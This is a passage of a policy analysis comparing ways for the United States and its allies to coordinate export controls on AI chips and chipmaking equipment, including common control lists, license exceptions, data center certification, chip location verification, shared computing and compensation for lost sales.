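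A similar system for AI chips would restrict the United States as well as its allies. If the H200 had been on a CoCom-style list in January 2026, the United States would have needed the consent of the Netherlands, Japan and every other member before licensing sales to China. This veto over American sales gives allies a good reason to want such a system and American officials a good reason to avoid it.

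A new CoCom would also cost its members more than the original did. The Soviet bloc was a minor customer for most Western technology companies, while China accounted for nearly 39 percent of the big chip toolmakers' sales in 2024. China could also retaliate by cutting off mineral exports to members. SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) argues that Washington usually responds to Chinese economic pressure with condemnation and new partnerships rather than direct retaliation, so a member whose supply was cut off could expect sympathy but perhaps little other help.

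### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 members. According to CEPA's *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation*, it merged a G7 plan to control dual-use goods related to terrorism with an effort by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to limit conventional arms transfers. Neither aimed to keep one rival technologically behind.

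Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common control lists, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Changes to the lists require consensus, and Russia's membership has hampered revisions, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Takes New Approach for Export Controls on Quantum Computing*. This arrangement is poorly suited to AI chips, because Russia can block a tighter list and allies cannot stop each other's sales to China. Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, is not a member.

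Many allies based their export control laws on Wassenaar. Institut Montaigne notes that the Wassenaar list remains the foundation of European controls, although American and Chinese restrictions now go far beyond it. Until August 2024, South Korea's law allowed the government to require licenses only for items on lists that the international regimes had adopted by consensus. In practice, a Russian veto could limit what South Korea controlled. Allen and Goldston write that South Korea then amended the law to cover items controlled through "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation," which could include cooperation among a smaller group of allies. By March 2025, it had not used the new power on advanced chip technology.

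### Six proposals compared

The table compares six ways to build a joint system. The United States and its allies have not agreed on terms for mutual recognition, shared computing or compensation, so the table gives one possible design for each.

| Proposal | Who could join | Who decides | What members receive | How cheating comes to light | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common control lists | Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment | The members together | A say in one another's controls | Shared records of orders and refusals | Governments, and companies that lose sales |
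| License-free trade for equivalent controls | Countries that match an American control | BIS | Trade in that item without licenses | Each member's own enforcement | Each government |
| Mutual recognition of data center security | Countries that inspect to a common standard | The government that inspects the site | One approval that every member accepts | Inspections and customer records | Mostly data center owners |
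| Chips that report their location | Countries that may import AI chips | The US commerce secretary | Possibly larger or faster shipments | Signals, audits and sworn statements | Mostly chip designers and owners |
| Shared computing facilities | Governments that contribute | A board of contributors | Computing time | The operator's usage records | The contributors |
| Compensation for lost sales | Countries whose companies give up sales | The governments that pay | Money, orders or insurance | Audits of sales | Mostly American taxpayers |

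### Common control lists

Proposals for a small group with its own control lists have circulated for several years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Wolf and Weinstein saw an opportunity for such a group because allies had changed their export laws for strategic aims beyond those of the four existing regimes, which deal mainly with weapons. In *COCOM 2.0*, Bhandari (2024) explored a new regime modeled on CoCom as a way for allies and technology companies to find common ground on recent American controls. A CSIS proposal, summarized in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Control Regime Proposed for Critical Technologies*, would cover semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and telecommunications.

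A group dealing only with chips would have less to agree on. It could start with the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and add Germany because ASML depends on German suppliers. Most governments do not formally recognize Taiwan as a state, so it might have to match the group's control lists without signing an agreement. This should be workable, since Taiwan already restricts exports of 12 categories of wafer-making equipment to China.

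Allen and Goldston's March 2025 version needs no new organization. They recommend that each ally:

- restrict its citizens from helping advanced chip plants in China;
- adopt restrictions on AI chips and related technology that apply to all of China;
- write its own version of the foreign direct product rule;
- raise penalties for violations;
- spend more on licensing and enforcement.

If every ally did this, the result would be close to a common system, although governments could still interpret the same rule differently.

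The members would need to share information to catch violations. Allen and Goldston describe a case in which TSMC made chips for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, which then passed them to Huawei. A supplier that sees only its own orders may not recognize such a customer as a front. If members shared records of the applications they refused, a company that Japan had turned down could not simply apply to the Netherlands next.

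Catching violators achieves little if the penalties are small. BIS fined the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000, about 3 percent of the shipments' value, for sending wafers to a company on the Entity List. At that rate, any company with a profit margin above 3 percent would still make money on the sale, even if it were certain to be caught. Allied enforcement is also thinly funded. Germany planned to give its export control office just over half as much in 2025 as the $222.4 million BIS received in 2024.

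Unreliable American policy is the most serious obstacle to common control lists. A think tank cited in Export Compliance Daily's *EU Can Still Seek Export Control Cooperation With US Despite Dormant TTC* (2025) saw signs of a "return to unilateralism" and expected the United States to tighten its chip controls, then demand that other countries comply. The MATCH Act, which would impose American controls on allies that miss a deadline, closely fits this prediction. The United States has also loosened controls without allied consent. A Dutch minister who banned ASML from servicing machines in China would have to justify the ban to the company while Nvidia is allowed to sell H200s there.

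Congress could answer part of this objection by putting American restrictions into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A law would be more reliable than a regulation that officials can rewrite, but 18 months is short compared with the life of a lithography machine. A better answer would be a reciprocal clause that lets allies relax comparable restrictions if Washington licenses a listed product for China. American officials would then have to weigh the loss of Dutch and Japanese cooperation before approving a sale.

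Allies would also need to believe that the controls serve their own interests. Allen and Goldston cite former American officials who said that allied governments do not see the security justification. Allied governments can change their views quickly, however. Allied officials told CSIS that after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine they imposed restrictions on Russia that they had previously thought would require new laws. They have had no comparable shock from China, so legal authority alone is unlikely to produce a new CoCom.

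### License-free trade for equivalent controls

The United States already has a small working model of a joint system. On September 6, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) put new controls on quantum computers, advanced metal 3D printers, some chipmaking items, and the technology for gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use in their newest processes. The Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted these controls, but between two and eight other countries had, depending on the item.

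BIS first required a license to export the items to any country, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. It then created a license exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries with equivalent rules. A company needs no special certificate to use the exception and files no reports.

BIS grants the exception item by item, whereas the December 2024 equipment exemption was all-or-nothing. Initially, Italy and the United Kingdom qualified for most items, while Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Spain qualified for some. Under the September system, a government that controls quantum computers but not 3D printers gets license-free trade only in quantum computers. Allies therefore gain license-free trade with each new control they adopt, and Washington can respond to a gap in an ally's controls without threatening that ally's whole industry.

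The first list did not include the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, three of the most important countries for making AI chips. The system was also easier to start because the items it covered had small markets. In many cases, BIS did not have to persuade the partner governments because they had already adopted the controls.

For AI chips, the exception would be most useful to countries whose buyers now need a license. If Singapore adopted its own license requirement for sending AI chips onward to China and other restricted destinations, BIS could let ordinary Singaporean buyers import chips freely again. Singapore would be enforcing its own law rather than another country's. Germany would gain nothing from this, because its companies need no license now.

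Critics can fairly object that Washington would take away allies' access and then restore it only if they adopted equivalent controls. BIS alone decides whether another country's controls are equivalent. It also keeps the list of eligible countries on its website, outside the regulations. Miller & Chevalier notes that this probably makes it easier to add countries, but it presumably makes it easier to remove them too. BIS could make the offer more attractive by publishing its test for equivalence and promising, for example, six months' notice before removing a country. Enforcement would still be a weakness, because a country can have good laws but too few inspectors to check warehouses.

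### Mutual recognition of data center security

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the validated end-user system to data centers in countries where AI chip exports require a license, except countries under arms embargoes. But American officials review every applicant, which is slow and gives other governments little reason to develop their own inspections.

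Under mutual recognition, allied governments would agree on one security standard and accept each other's approvals. The United States and the EU set a precedent in customs in 2012, when they agreed to recognize each other's trusted traders. These are companies that customs officers inspect less often because they have proved that their supply chains are secure.

A German cloud company needs an American license to import chips into Malaysia, while Microsoft does not. Under a joint system, German officials could inspect the company's Malaysian site, with Malaysia's permission, and certify it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would then treat the site much as it treats Microsoft's, because approval would depend on good security rather than an American headquarters. Malaysian officials could eventually certify local companies themselves.

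A shared system could also close a gap in the November 2026 rule, which apparently lets a Chinese company avoid the threshold by splitting its rentals among unrelated operators. If operators reported large rentals to a common register, governments could add up each customer's rentals across operators and countries.

The strongest objection is that companies would look for the most lenient inspector. If one member approved data centers after only a quick look at their paperwork, every other member would have to trust those approvals. To prevent this, members could make unannounced visits to one another's approved sites, and any member could suspend recognition of a site that failed. Cloud companies would also resist giving customer information to several governments. To limit this problem, the register could cover only companies from arms-embargoed countries and record only the customer's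 ultimate parent company and the amount of compute.

### Chips that report their location

The Diffusion Rule's caps limited honest buyers because BIS could not tell where their chips would end up. If BIS could locate chips after delivery, it would have less need to limit how many a country buys. A July 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), made this argument, predicting that better detection of smuggling could let more partners receive "streamlined and larger shipments."

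The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defense bill in June would require a security mechanism for AI data center chips sent to any foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to check whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. The commerce secretary could choose among several methods, including:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the data center;
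- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that the secretary considers reliable, that it still has all its chips;
- location checks using signals between the chip and a trusted server.

The signals work because nothing travels faster than light. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers. A chip in Hong Kong, roughly 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply over fiber. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. However, someone who extracted the secret key could have another device in Singapore answer for the missing chip.

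Whether Nvidia could easily add these checks is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could add the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about the conversation. The bill does not oblige the secretary to require hardware changes, so Nvidia might be able to comply through software.

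Inspections are simpler, but Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" ones. An operator who knows when an inspection is coming can prepare for it. Surprise visits could be effective without checking every chip. Suppose an operator has secretly sold 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, and an inspector asks to see 50 picked at random from the delivery records. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 percent. If the operator has sold only 100, the chance falls to about 39 percent, so the inspector would need a larger sample or repeated visits.

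Once the act became law, the commerce secretary would have 270 days to propose regulations and a year to put the requirement into effect. If the final defense bill keeps the June text and becomes law in December, chips exported from the end of 2027 would need a mechanism. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* announced the committee's approval in March. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the committee's versions of this bill, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act all had significant bipartisan support.

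The program would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates spending of $12 million through 2031 for the committee's version. Chip designers and data center owners would presumably pay for most of the software, inspections and paperwork, and could pass the cost on to customers.

Allies may object more to the surveillance than to the cost. The secretary could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, while chips inside the United States would be exempt. A German company that now buys chips without a license would take on a new obligation and be promised nothing in return. The June text calls only for "any recommendations" from the secretary on easing controls for countries that use the mechanisms. Some buyers will also fear that Washington could later use the same software to disable their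 chips.

The bill's sponsors tried to address that fear. The text does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside an approved area. The secretary can also set different requirements for different regions, which could mean an annual inventory in Germany and location signals in Malaysia. An allied version could go further by letting each government run its own servers and notify the others only when a chip goes missing. This would still not solve the problem of remote access.

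### Shared computing facilities

Allied governments could also buy chips together, put them in a few well-guarded data centers and share the computing time. The EU's gigafactories, where member states and the EU buy time on the same machines, are the closest existing model. A wider allied program could put its data centers in countries with plentiful electricity, such as Canada or Norway, and open them to countries that cannot easily build their own.

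A small member could then train a large model without importing thousands of chips, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. Assured access could also protect the equipment controls. The Carnegie Endowment warned that if Washington cut countries off from AI chips, those countries would have a strong incentive to help Chinese chipmakers, because China might become their only reliable source.

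The cost would be high, but a group of governments could afford it. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, not including buildings, electricity and replacements. A country that paid a tenth of the total cost could receive a tenth of the computing time and divide it among its universities, companies and public agencies. The members would have to agree in advance on rules for military work and for renting time to outsiders. The operator's records should show who used the chips, though not always what they were training.

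Members of a shared data center would still depend on the host government, which could cut them off in a dispute, and on Washington, which could refuse to license replacement chips. Spreading the chips across several countries would reduce the first risk. If Canada and Norway each hosted one site and each owned half the chips at both, Canada could not cut off Norway without risking its own chips in Norway. Members would have no similar protection against the United States unless it also placed chips it depends on at the shared sites. Shared computing is therefore more useful for countries that lack scale than for those that mainly fear American pressure.

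### Compensation for lost sales

The other proposals can make controls more effective but still leave some countries worse off. Suppose that country B in the earlier example cares less about China's chip industry and values each machine denied at only $500,000. If both countries stop selling, B's total is $40 million, compared with $50 million if both sell, so B would be right to refuse. But A gains $30 million from joint controls, so it could pay B $15 million. A would then have $65 million and B $55 million, and both would be better off than without an agreement.

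The payment works only if it depends on B not selling. B could make $95 million by selling while A did not, far more than A's payment would bring it. If B cheated, A would have to stop paying and start selling again immediately, or it would keep paying B while losing customers to it.

Fully compensating a toolmaker such as ASML would be expensive. By one estimate, the MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. If that figure covers one year and a third of it is profit, replacing the profit would take $3 billion a year, 12 times the announced size of the Pax Silica Fund. Japanese and American companies would expect similar treatment.

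A company's losses would also be hard to measure. The big toolmakers' sales to China rose by 66 percent in the two years after the first controls, so a payment based on early forecasts would have compensated companies for losses they never had. American voters might reasonably ask why they should support one of Europe's most valuable companies. But the New York Fed's study found no evidence that American suppliers replaced the Chinese customers they lost, so some losses are probably real and lasting.

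Governments could avoid some of these problems by offering toolmakers orders instead of cash. New American chip plants need Dutch and Japanese machines, and long-term purchase agreements would help toolmakers plan without anyone having to estimate lost sales to China. The MATCH Act already requires officials to brief Congress on possible incentives for allies, but it does not guarantee any.

Insurance against Chinese retaliation, such as a shared mineral stockpile, might give allies more protection for the money. In December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Japan has faced similar threats. Members could draw on the stockpile to help whichever country China targeted, and they would use it up only if China carried out a threat.
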